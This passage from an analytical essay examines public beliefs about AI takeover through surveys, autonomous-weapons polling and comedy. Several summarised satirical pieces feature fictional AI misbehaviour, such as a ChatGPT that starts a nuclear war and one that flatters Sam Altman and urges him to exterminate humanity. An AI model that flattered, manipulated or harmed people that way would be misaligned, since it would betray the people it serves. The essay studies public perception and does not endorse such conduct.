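The second comparison was between people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically and people who did not. Nader and colleagues reported that the first group was 1.3 times more likely to believe in a takeover, a statistically significant difference (p = .005). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no relationship. The paper includes the counts, so readers can check the result.

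| View of AI in entertainment | Ticked "take over the world" | Did not tick it | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 108 | 347 | 23.7% |
| Not realistic | 33 | 142 | 18.9% |

The odds of ticking the box were 108 to 347 in the first group and 33 to 142 in the second. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of (108 × 142) / (33 × 347), or 1.34, which agrees with the published 1.3. The usual test for a table like this is the chi-square test, which compares the counts with those expected if the two answers were unrelated. With no relationship, about 102 people in the first group would have ticked the box, and 108 did. The calculation is

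χ² = 630 × (108 × 142 − 33 × 347)² / (455 × 175 × 141 × 489) ≈ 1.7

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19, not 0.005. A gap at least this large would turn up in roughly one sample in five even if views on realism were unrelated to belief in a takeover. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the counts are compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a doubling of the odds.

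The published figure must therefore come from another test or be a mistake. The researchers may have included the other 592 respondents, who appear in neither row. If all of them answered both questions, 87 ticked the takeover box, or about 15%. A test on all three groups would then give about p = .001, which is significant but isn't the published figure either. It would also support a different conclusion, because most of the contrast would be between people who find entertainment realistic and people with no opinion. The paper's methods section also rules out chi-square tests on questions where people could tick several answers, as they could on the takeover question.

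The same check shows that two other differences are too large to attribute to chance. Among people who found entertainment realistic, 54% thought AI could replace human jobs, compared with 69% of those who didn't. For surveillance, the figures were 45% and 59%. People who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI, by a reported factor of 2.8.

The paper's firmest results provide little evidence about fear of a takeover. They fit somewhat better with the complaint that films draw attention away from ordinary harms, since people who trusted the portrayals worried less about jobs and surveillance. But they don't establish it. People who follow the news closely may have learned about surveillance there and come to trust film portrayals less, and people who already like AI may find cheerful films about it more believable.

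### Eight stories in Britain

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and weighted the answers to match the population. The survey ended early for the 15% who had not heard of AI or weren't sure if they had. The rest read one-sentence versions of eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. They said whether they had heard each one, then rated how they felt about it and how likely it was to come true, on scales from 1 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely" and 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

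| Story | What AI might do | Heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
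| Immortality | Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Alienation | Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The uprising story was the third best known, and 30% of respondents called it likely, almost twice as many as called it unlikely. But the statement they rated was much milder than the researchers' name for it. Computers could become "more powerful than us" without a war or any deaths, and a respondent might have been thinking of chess or the stock market. The 30% therefore can't be counted as believers in a robot uprising, or compared with the 19% of Americans who thought AI could take over the world.

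The military story resembles the first step of Skynet's story, in which an army adopts smarter weapons because they work. More people in this survey thought the military story was likely than thought the uprising story was, but fewer were concerned about it. They were apparently more worried by the ending of the *Terminator* plot than by the decision that starts it.

Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Another 36 gave little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues said that 14 people were too few to support conclusions about fiction, but they worried that picturing AI with a body might lead people to think about armed robots instead of biased algorithms. The mentions of robots could come from films, newspaper pictures, toys or real factories, and people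 can know the story of *The Terminator* without having watched it.

One result counts slightly against the idea that newspaper pictures spread the story. Cave and colleagues noted that British tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator above harmless news about AI, so they were surprised that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising story than better-off people (39% against 47%). If people learned the story mainly from tabloid pictures, and if these groups read the tabloids more, the opposite result would be more likely. Men were more likely than women to know the story (48% against 39%). Cave and colleagues suggested that this was because writers had long aimed science fiction at adolescent boys.

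The respondents didn't seem to share the heroes' confidence that ordinary people can change the future. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said that companies would go ahead regardless or that nobody would ask them, and one wrote that "our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". The question was about influence on a technology, so the answers don't show who respondents thought would win a war with it. They do show that some of the public already held people responsible, despite having seen machines as the villains.

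### Knowing the film and expecting the war

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In the paper's own survey of 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, 40% said they learned about AI from films or television shows, slightly fewer than mentioned social media (45%) or television reports (42%). Personal experience with AI products was mentioned by 13%. The respondents came from online panels, which overrepresent city dwellers in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

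Kelley and colleagues also asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". They sorted mentions of Skynet or the Terminator under "futuristic", which includes both pleasant and unpleasant answers, rather than under "worrying". This seems sensible, since someone who names the film may be frightened, joking or just identifying the subject. Elsewhere in the survey, an Australian respondent wrote that AI might be the start of something amazing or "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". That respondent used the film to describe one of two possible outcomes and did not say how likely it was.

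A later German study suggests why surveys should ask separately about dread and expectation. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,100 people each rate a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. One statement was that AI would perceive humans as a threat, which is roughly Skynet's motive in the 1984 film. Across all the statements, perceived risks and benefits explained nearly all the variation in how positively people rated an outcome, and how likely they thought it was made no significant difference. A respondent can therefore find Skynet horrifying without expecting anything like it to happen, and a survey that measured only the horror would wrongly count that person as a believer.

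People can also use fiction to object to a machine they don't expect to conquer the world. After the New York Police Department acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. According to Nader and colleagues, City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the department's decision to deploy the dogs. The councillors were objecting to one police force's use of a particular machine. The contract ended in April 2021, though nobody can say whether the department would have kept the dogs if the episode had never aired.

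## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots: testing whether the name frightens people

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each one. In April 2013, it and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty against such weapons.

The campaign's case has little to do with films, though its name could be a film title. The laws of war require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, and to hold back if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Campaigners doubt that a machine can make either judgement. They also argue that letting a machine decide to kill offends human dignity, and that governments may go to war more readily if they can send robots.

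An autonomous weapon has no desires of its own, and it can be dangerous even when it works as intended. It may kill the people its owners sent it to kill, or it may mistake a farmer for a soldier. In both cases, the people who built, bought and deployed it are responsible. Fear of these weapons therefore differs from fear of extinction by AI. A person can support the treaty and think the extinction argument is nonsense, or accept the extinction argument and care little about the treaty, because a system far more capable than people could presumably find other ways to kill them.

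Skynet's story combines the two fears, because the machine takes over the army's weapons. Critics said the campaign was exploiting this. Greg McNeal of *Forbes* accused it of scare-mongering with Hollywood archetypes, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends autonomous weapons, said the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". If the critics were right, the campaigners should have been the ones bringing up the films, and calling the weapons killer robots should have made people oppose them more. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, investigated both predictions.

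### Who brought up the films

Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on long interviews with leading campaigners and her own observations at campaign events. She had already described much of what she saw in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for the political science website Good Authority. She wrote that reporters were comparing military robots to the Terminator as early as 2007. Two years later, a group of worried scientists and philosophers formed a committee and asked disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they thought people would treat the subject as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears.

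So the name came after the film comparisons. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that people can protect themselves from an insult by adopting it. He advised mentioning science fiction once, since everyone was thinking of it anyway, and then moving on to the real world. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said its first press release had stated that the campaign was not talking about the Terminator. The campaign chose a friendly robot called David Wreckham as its mascot. Campaigners used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers.

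In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. Only defenders of the weapons referred to science fiction, and they used it to portray the campaign as hysterical. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Newspapers used the films most freely. The *Wall Street Journal* printed "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" above a still from *RoboCop*.

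Carpenter relied partly on the campaigners' own account of their motives, and her article defends them. The campaigners also did not avoid films altogether. The reference list of *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* includes two pieces that Wareham wrote in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" for the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch's. Since these were the organisations' own sites, no newspaper editor chose the headlines. Campaigners also said they used "killer robots" in public because ordinary people would understand it, and films are presumably one reason they do. Still, Carpenter's observations count against the idea that the campaign introduced Hollywood into the debate.

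### Two names for one weapon

She tested the second part of the charge with a survey. In May 2013 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose whom to kill. Half read a dry description of autonomous "weapons", while the other half read about "lethal robots". Another question, about the campaign for a ban, used the phrase "killer robots" for one half of the sample and "fully autonomous weapons" for the other. If the name frightens people into opposition, respondents who read about robots should have been more hostile to the weapons and more supportive of the campaign.

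The wording had no noticeable effect. Most respondents opposed the weapons under either description, and nearly 40% of the whole sample opposed them strongly. The small differences between the two halves of the sample were within the margin of error. A majority also supported the campaign, whichever name the question used for it.

The size of that margin matters. With about 500 people in each half and opinion split fairly evenly, the 95% margin on the difference between the halves is

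1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.06

or about six percentage points. A survey of this size could easily miss a name that moved opinion by three points. It would very probably have caught one that moved opinion by fifteen, and an effect of roughly that size is what someone would need in order to blame the name for most of the public's hostility.

The average effect could also be zero if the name frightened some respondents and amused about as many others. Some of the campaign's sympathisers worried that a comic-book name would make a serious subject easy to dismiss. The survey also measured support and opposition rather than fear itself, so people who already opposed the weapons could have found "killer robots" scarier without changing their answer.

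Respondents also gave reasons in their own words. Most opponents cited moral principles, such as the need for human judgement or for someone to answer for mistakes, and some feared that a tyrant could use the machines. Few mentioned science fiction. Opposition was strongest among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, according to openDemocracy, and at both ends of the political spectrum. This would be surprising if the hostility came from people who knew these weapons only from films. Supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, although Good Authority notes that serving soldiers in the survey did not share this hope.

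But people do not always know why they believe something. A respondent who first felt uneasy about armed machines while watching *The Terminator* at fourteen might sincerely explain the unease twenty years later as a concern about accountability.

### The science-fiction fans

In 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis, *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?*, which they summarized for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample saw the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, so it served as a prime, and half saw it afterwards. Some people read questions about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons".

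Young and Carpenter found no significant difference in opposition between people who read different names, or between people who saw the list first and people who saw it last. But respondents who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other respondents, and the gap was wider when the list came first. Only the most devoted fans showed this pattern.

The fans' greater opposition is only a correlation, and they may have disliked the idea of armed machines before they saw any of the films. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order. If reminding fans of the films made them more hostile, the films probably influenced their opinion at that moment.

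Even this result is weaker if it rests on a small number of people. If a tenth of the sample, 100 people, were devoted fans, with 50 in each order, the margin on the difference between the two groups of 50 would be about 20 points by the formula above, so only a very large effect would stand out from chance. The result also deserves less weight if the researchers examined many groups. Testing five unrelated groups at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

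The 2018 paper probably reuses the answers from the 2013 survey, which also had 1,000 respondents and also varied whether the film questions came first. In 2014 Carpenter reported that neither having seen the films nor being reminded of them made a significant difference. If the data are the same, the fan effect appeared only in a second analysis, and the finding about the name has been tested once, not twice. A new sample could test whether the fans' reaction is real.

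Even if fans made up a tenth of the public and became 15 points more hostile to the weapons when reminded of films, overall opposition would rise by only 1.5 points. Most Americans in the survey opposed the weapons, so the fans cannot explain much of that majority. Young and Carpenter concluded that worries about the weapons themselves were the more likely cause.

Their conclusion about the name was well supported, but their conclusion about films in general was less so. A list of titles is only a brief reminder, so it can't test cultivation. If a century of fictional robot revolts had made all Americans a little warier of armed machines, both halves of the sample would have been equally wary, and the experiment would have found no difference between them.

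### Horowitz's objection

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the opposition would last once people heard the case for the weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he repeated a version of Carpenter's question and gave some respondents extra information. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops. Some read that they were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not.

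Among respondents given none of this information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them, broadly in line with Carpenter's result. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that public opposition was "contextual".

The dispute mattered because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war. Where no treaty covers a weapon, the clause protects civilians through custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch had appealed to public conscience in arguing for a ban. Horowitz thought it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated public conscience, because a sentence or two about their usefulness could change people's answers.

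Carpenter replied that Horowitz had measured something else. She argued that more people will accept a weapon if they are told it works and will save their soldiers, just as more people accept torture in a poll that assumes it will find the bomb in time. In her view, conscience was supposed to restrain people in exactly those cases. She also complained that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons and had not told anyone that they might malfunction or kill civilians, fears her own respondents had raised without prompting.

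In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Because people already opposed the weapons, he had left out a scenario in which they were worse than others, but he strongly suspected that it would increase opposition. He also pointed out a weakness in Carpenter's plain question, since a pacifist who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

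Carpenter and Horowitz both found that more Americans opposed the weapons than supported them, and both accepted that the wording of a question can change the answer. They disagreed about which answer should count. Carpenter wanted people's unprompted moral view. Horowitz thought most people had barely considered the subject, so their first reaction might change once politicians and generals made their case in a public debate.

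Horowitz's results make the test of the name a little more convincing. His respondents changed their answers when they learned what a weapon could do for their own side. If nothing could change people's answers, it would mean little that the name "killer robots" didn't. He used a convenience sample that was not representative of the country, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people pay more attention to what the weapon does than to what the question calls it.

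### Opinion outside the United States

A poll from December 2018 also suggests that opposition doesn't depend on the name. Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and explained that these differ from drones whose targets humans select. Overall, 61% opposed their use in war and 22% supported it (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The campaign commissioned the poll (Human Rights Watch, 2019), but the wording was not at all sensational. India was the clear exception, with 50% in favour and 37% against.

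Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, asked people directly about stories of AI in war. YouGov surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents considered four kinds of story. In one, smarter weapons attack or protect their makers. In another, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. The other two are about what it means to be human and about machines as companions.

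The smarter-weapons story was the best known in all four countries, and the one most respondents picked as the greatest influence on their thinking. The uprising story came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence and 34% said none of the four stories had influenced them. In their own words, respondents often described worries about humans using AI for bad purposes, or about machines that malfunction. Bode and colleagues concluded that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed".

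The survey also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such technology in real life.

| Country | Influenced by popular culture | Could not say how |
|---|---|---|
| India | 57% | 50% |
| United States | 51% | 42% |
| France | 39% | 58% |
| Japan | Most common answer was "unsure" (51%) | 76% |

The second column shows how many people answered "I don't know" when asked to explain. According to the paper's conclusion, most respondents in France felt influenced, but the figure in its results is 39%. Few people directly linked a story to a rule they wanted. About 15% of the Indian explanations were unusable, including some that appeared to come from an AI system.

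Half of the Americans thought that popular culture had influenced them, but the earlier experiment found no general effect from reminding people of the films. The films may have influenced people years before, so that a fresh reminder would add nothing. Or people may have just agreed with a plausible suggestion, since the idea of influence came from the question and many then couldn't say what the influence was. Bode and colleagues did not claim that the stories had caused anyone's opinion.

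The Indian responses cast doubt on the assumption that films influence people by frightening them. More respondents in India than in the other three countries said that popular culture had shaped their views, and Indian respondents also wrote more positively about military AI. India was also the country most favourable to the weapons in the Ipsos poll, which surveyed different people four years earlier. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named particular works, mostly films such as *Robot*. Such films may have made some respondents want a powerful machine on their side, as John Connor has in *Terminator 2*.

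The most recent experiment returns to the argument between Horowitz and Carpenter. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They registered their plans beforehand so that they couldn't choose hypotheses to fit the results. Their institute summarised the findings in February 2026. Earlier experiments had mostly used American respondents and often made the targets terrorists, which may have raised approval. This one varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

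Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others. The experiment told people about a drawback, which is part of what Carpenter had found missing from Horowitz's experiment. The results also support Horowitz's view that opinion depends on context, and they do so in more than one country. But the experiment did not test the name "killer robots" or remind anyone of a film.

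### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 supporters of a ban released their own film, *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also warns of extinction by AI, made it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and campaigners showed it in Geneva during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, which lasts about eight minutes, an executive on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to pierce a skull. He offers his customers a batch large enough to kill half a city, "the bad half". News reports then describe attacks by such drones on politicians from one party, and later on students who had shared a political video. At the end, Russell appears and says that the technology already exists in separate pieces.

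The drones in the film work exactly as the salesman promised and never revolt. The attackers are people, though nobody finds out who they are. Viewers who picture AI danger as Skynet would learn instead that cheap, obedient weapons could let a small group kill many chosen people without getting caught. The firm that sells the drones is as much a villain as whoever sends them. This is close to the view of critics who locate the danger in the people who build and use AI, even though the institute behind the film is better known for locating it in AI itself.

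Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, criticised the film the following month in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could build such a drone, but he thought the disaster depended on unrealistic assumptions: that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that defences against them would fail, and that terrorists would acquire large numbers and coordinate an attack with them. In effect, he was arguing that the film's detailed plot made the disaster seem more likely than it was, the same error that Tversky and Kahneman had found in their forecasters.

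Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine. They were less confident than Scharre about defences, and argued that a treaty could stop arms manufacturers from mass-producing such weapons. The treaty argument addresses part of Scharre's criticism, because a terrorist group would find it much harder to build thousands of drones than to buy them, but it doesn't show that the attacks in the film are likely.

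Millions of people have watched *Slaughterbots* online, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether it changed anyone's mind. View counts can't show this, because people who already wanted a ban were probably more likely to watch the film and share it. Researchers could test its effect by randomly assigning people to watch it or not, then asking them about autonomous weapons and, separately, about extinction. If only the answers about weapons changed, viewers would have treated the two dangers as separate.

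## Comedy and mock news about robot takeovers

Comedians have joked about robot uprisings since at least the 1990s. A sketch or headline has little room for explanation, so what its writers leave unexplained roughly shows what they thought the audience already knew. Some of the jokes ridicule the fear of robots. In others, the robots have already won and people carry on as usual. Several of the more recent ones make a company or its chief executive the danger.

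### Insurance against robots

On 18 November 1995 the American sketch show *Saturday Night Live* broadcast a fake commercial for Old Glory Insurance, which insures old people against robot attacks. The presenter is Sam Waterston, who was then playing an upright prosecutor in a television drama. Beale's *Robot Attack Protection From Old Glory Insurance* quotes him saying that robots are everywhere and that "they eat old people's medicine for fuel". The commercial also includes a warning that people who deny that robots exist may be robots themselves.

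The joke only works if the audience is sure there are no such robots. It works better if they have also seen real commercials that scare old people into buying insurance, because the sketch mocks the sellers more than the buyers. These robots fit the extinction argument better than Skynet does in one respect, which is that they have no grudge against old people and only want the fuel those people own. But the audience is laughing at that idea and wouldn't take it as a serious account of how machines could do harm.

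The joke in the warning about people who deny that robots exist is that any denial counts as evidence. Tucson Weekly's blog post *All Hail Our Robot Masters* (2009) made the same joke about a real teenager, Daniel Carrillo, the president of a high-school robotics team. An interviewer had asked him whether he worried about his robot becoming self-aware and taking over the world. Carrillo said he didn't, because it had no artificial intelligence and "it's us telling it what to do". The post replied that he would say exactly that if the robot were planning to enslave everyone. Carrillo's answer correctly described his robot. The interviewer could ask a schoolboy this because both of them knew it was a standard question about robots, and neither seems to have been frightened by it.

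### Robots already in charge

Below that exchange, the blogger posted a video by The Onion, an American mock newspaper, called "Are We Giving The Robots That Run Our Society Too Much Power?" The video was at least a year old, because Sanford (2008) had linked to it in *The Future?* on 10 January 2008. Beale (2008) posted it again that March in *Are Humans Giving Robots Too Much Power?*

The video imitates a television discussion programme, and most of the joke is in its title. The words "that run our society" mean the takeover has already happened, so the panel debates only whether it has gone slightly too far. In WILL's *Transcript* of a radio interview about The Onion's history, a guest describes the paper's persona as an "all-knowing, all-encompassing" news source. A presenter with that manner never seems surprised, so he can discuss the end of human rule as an ordinary policy question.

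To get the joke, viewers need to know how such programmes work and to suspect that journalists would hold a balanced debate about anything. The robots come across fairly well, while the panellists and the public look foolish for giving the robots power and then ceasing to notice it. This is closer to *R.U.R.*, in which robots are so convenient that nobody dares to demand an end to their production, than to Skynet's war.

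The best-known joke about accepting a takeover was originally about ants, not robots. In "Deep Space Homer", an episode of *The Simpsons* first broadcast on 24 February 1994, NASA sends Homer Simpson into space to improve its television ratings, and he breaks an ant farm on board the shuttle. The newsreader Kent Brockman sees the ants and concludes that giant ones are about to conquer the Earth. In a speech quoted in Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?*, he welcomes "our new insect overlords" and offers to help round up other people "to toil in their underground sugar caves".

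The writers are mocking Brockman, who reaches an enormous conclusion from a single picture and changes sides before anyone has attacked. Other people then replaced the ants in his line with whatever they liked. Linguists call a phrase with a replaceable part a snowclone. In February 2011, Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was about to lose to Watson, a room-sized IBM computer. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that he wrote on his screen, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords."

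In Jennings's version, the speaker is a good loser making fun of himself, and the machine has only won a quiz. The linguist Ben Zimmer used his line to open an article attacking the claim that Watson understood language and arguing that the computer was less impressive than it looked. By January 2013 the phrase was familiar enough to use with almost no context. Someone with the initials S.S. created a petition on the White House website called *All Hail Our Robot Overlords!* (2013), filed it under civil rights and technology, and wrote only "So that is it" beneath the title.

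A Canadian newspaper, *The Leveller*, ran a more pointed version in 2018. A.I. Asimov (2018), presumably a pseudonym, wrote it as a notice from the AI systems that now produce the news. They complain that people keep attacking their drones, and remind them that thrown objects come down again and "could hurt fellow humans". Some politicians in the piece want to pause AI media temporarily to study its effects on society. The AI systems call this unnecessary and blame it on prejudice, in the tone of a company objecting to regulation. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for an actual pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

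### The chief executive as the danger

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, comedians could joke about a product their audience had used and an executive their audience could name, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had already joked about the subject himself, and his remarks left satirists little to exaggerate. Shin (2023) quotes him as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". She thought he was at least partly joking, but he also told an interviewer that the worst case could be "lights out" for humanity.

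In October 2023 the American humour website McSweeney's ran a piece in which the chief executive of *BattleBots* assures readers that there is "almost no danger" of his robots developing minds of their own and killing people. *BattleBots* is a television contest in which teams drive remote-controlled machines into each other, so there is no danger of the machines becoming self-aware, and the word "almost" makes the reassurance alarming. About five months earlier, the heads of several leading AI companies, including Altman, had signed the same statement on extinction risk as Yoshua Bengio, and they were still building AI. Readers who remembered that would get a joke about AI executives, while others would still get one about corporate reassurance, a much older target.

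A longer McSweeney's piece, *I Asked ChatGPT to Send a Terminator Back in Time*, takes its plot from the Terminator films. In 2032, ChatGPT has read the entire internet, become self-aware and decided to prevent the internet from existing. It sends a machine back to kill Al Gore because, "according to its best research", he invented the internet. The narrator asks ChatGPT to prevent its own creation by sending a second machine, but it politely declines because the request involves violence. ChatGPT then starts a nuclear war while he cries over the paradoxes. Afterwards, the robot puts a cold metal arm around his shoulder and tells him to leave time travel to the experts.

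The satire depends on readers knowing *The Terminator* well enough to recognise the robot that feels no pity or remorse. They also need some experience of ChatGPT, because the new material is based on the confident errors, prim refusals and soothing tone that people meet in ordinary use. ChatGPT refuses to help with one act of violence and then kills millions of people, which is a joke about safety rules that govern what a system says but not what it does. The narrator is also ridiculous, because he keeps asking ChatGPT for help even while standing on the ashes of his home town. ChatGPT's creators appear only briefly, when it claims that they had "a healthy dialogue" and agreed that it should shape the future.

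*Satirical Article*, by the news aggregator Feedbagel, summarises a story from The Onion about Altman. In it, ChatGPT persuades him that everyone is against him, that it is "the only friend he would ever need", and that he should "slowly eradicate all 8 billion people on earth", which it calls the best option left.

Readers will find this story funny only if they know that chatbots flatter people and sometimes encourage their delusions, but they don't need to know anything about robots. Skeptics often ask how a program without a body could hurt anyone, and in this story it would do so by persuading someone powerful. The machine is given no motive of its own and works entirely with Altman's grievances. He is responsible as the head of the company that made it, but he is also its first victim, and the writers mock him for trusting his own product.

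### Whether the target has changed

These pieces hardly ever make fun of the robots themselves. The older jokes were about an insurance company, a newsreader, a television panel and a public that had stopped paying attention. If anything has changed, it is which people the comedians mock. Before ChatGPT they mostly mocked people who sold, reported on or put up with the robots, and since then some have mocked the people who make AI. The *Leveller* piece is a partial exception, because its AI systems already talked like a company in 2018.

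Plenty of recent comedy is about AI that is incompetent rather than dangerous. In another Onion story, which Feedbagel summarises in *Satirical Piece*, ChatGPT insists for the sixtieth time that dogs are crustaceans, and Altman despairs. The writers are cruel to him, but the joke depends on the model being stupid, not on any threat to humanity. *Saturday Night Live* returned to machines and old people in a sketch about an app that animates a grandmother's family photographs. The app mangles her relatives and finally adds a nuclear explosion. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue on SNL, Ruins Grandma's Day* described the sketch as being about everyday frustration with products that don't work. In the show's 1995 sketch, a company sold an old woman protection from an imaginary machine, whereas the grandmother has a reasonable complaint about the product itself.

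*Area Man Angry AI Not Silver Bullet* (2025), an imitation of The Onion written partly by a language model, mocks people who expect too much of AI. Its main character sits in traffic beside a half-built car wash, furious that "immortal robot overlords" are not yet running the site. The piece also mocks an AI expert in the next car, who calls this a science-fiction fantasy but says it is "at least 5 years off", which is not very long.

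Other pieces do support the idea that satire has shifted towards companies. Feedbagel's *Satirical Article Mocks ChatGPT Safety Features with Absurd Proposals* describes an Onion list of invented features, such as an alert to parents whenever a teenager ridicules Sam Altman. The Canadian site The Beaverton had Altman discuss selling intelligence as a utility from a "skull-shaped volcano lair", according to Feedbagel's *Satirical piece portrays Sam Altman as villain*. The lair makes him a much older kind of film villain, though his threat is to charge people for intelligence.

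Anyone can pick examples to fit either story, so it is fairer to take all the pieces one outlet put under one label. The ten latest pieces McSweeney's had tagged "robots" by July 2024 go back to September 2018. Six came out before ChatGPT, and two of those have titles about companies, Amazon and Tesla. Of the four that came out afterwards, one is by the *BattleBots* chief executive, and "We Went Ahead and Made an AI Olympian" probably also mocks the makers. The other two are a robot vacuum cleaner's positive affirmations and "Why Yes, This Human Internment Camp Did Used to Be a Topgolf", in which the robots have apparently won and the speaker is making small talk about it.

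So companies were the target in two of six pieces before ChatGPT, and in one or two of four after it. That is no evidence of a change. Four pieces are also too few to reveal one. Suppose that all four later pieces had mocked companies, making six out of ten overall. If the order were random, the chance that the four latest would all be among those six is

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 0.07

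or about 7%, so even a perfect result would have been weak. The tag is also an unreliable guide, since the piece about ChatGPT and the Terminator isn't under it. Someone who wanted to settle the question would need several hundred pieces from several outlets, and people to classify them without knowing when they appeared.

These pieces also don't show how comedians have treated the public warnings of autumn 2026. The latest with a clear date is an April forum post by highplainsdem (2026), *The Onion just published a story about a ChatGPT risotto recipe*. It describes a one-paragraph story in which the recipe produces a Molotov cocktail, a reference to a real attack on Altman's home by a person, not an AI.

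### What people do with a message in a joke

A joke about AI could change what people think of the danger, whoever the joke targets. The most relevant research is about political comedy. In 2007 the communication researchers Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne published two studies of how students respond when a comedian makes a serious point.

In the first, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, read more closely and argue back less in their own minds, all of which should help a speaker persuade people. But they were also more likely to dismiss the message as only a joke, which is called message discounting. These results are correlations, and a student who already agreed with Maher would probably have laughed more and argued less whatever the effect of the humour.

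The second study was an experiment in which 204 undergraduates each read one of four versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. The versions were either more or less funny, and either named Rock as the source or did not. Students thought about the funny versions roughly as much as the serious ones but discounted them more, and immediately afterwards the funny versions were no more persuasive. A week later, the comic version had produced a sleeper effect, in which a message that people discounted at first becomes more persuasive with time. The usual explanation is that people remember the point but forget why they dismissed it.

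With about 102 students reading funny versions and 102 reading serious ones, the 95% margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(1/102 + 1/102) ≈ 0.27

standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A smaller difference in immediate persuasion, in either direction, could easily have gone unnoticed. The margin would be wider a week later if some students had dropped out by then.

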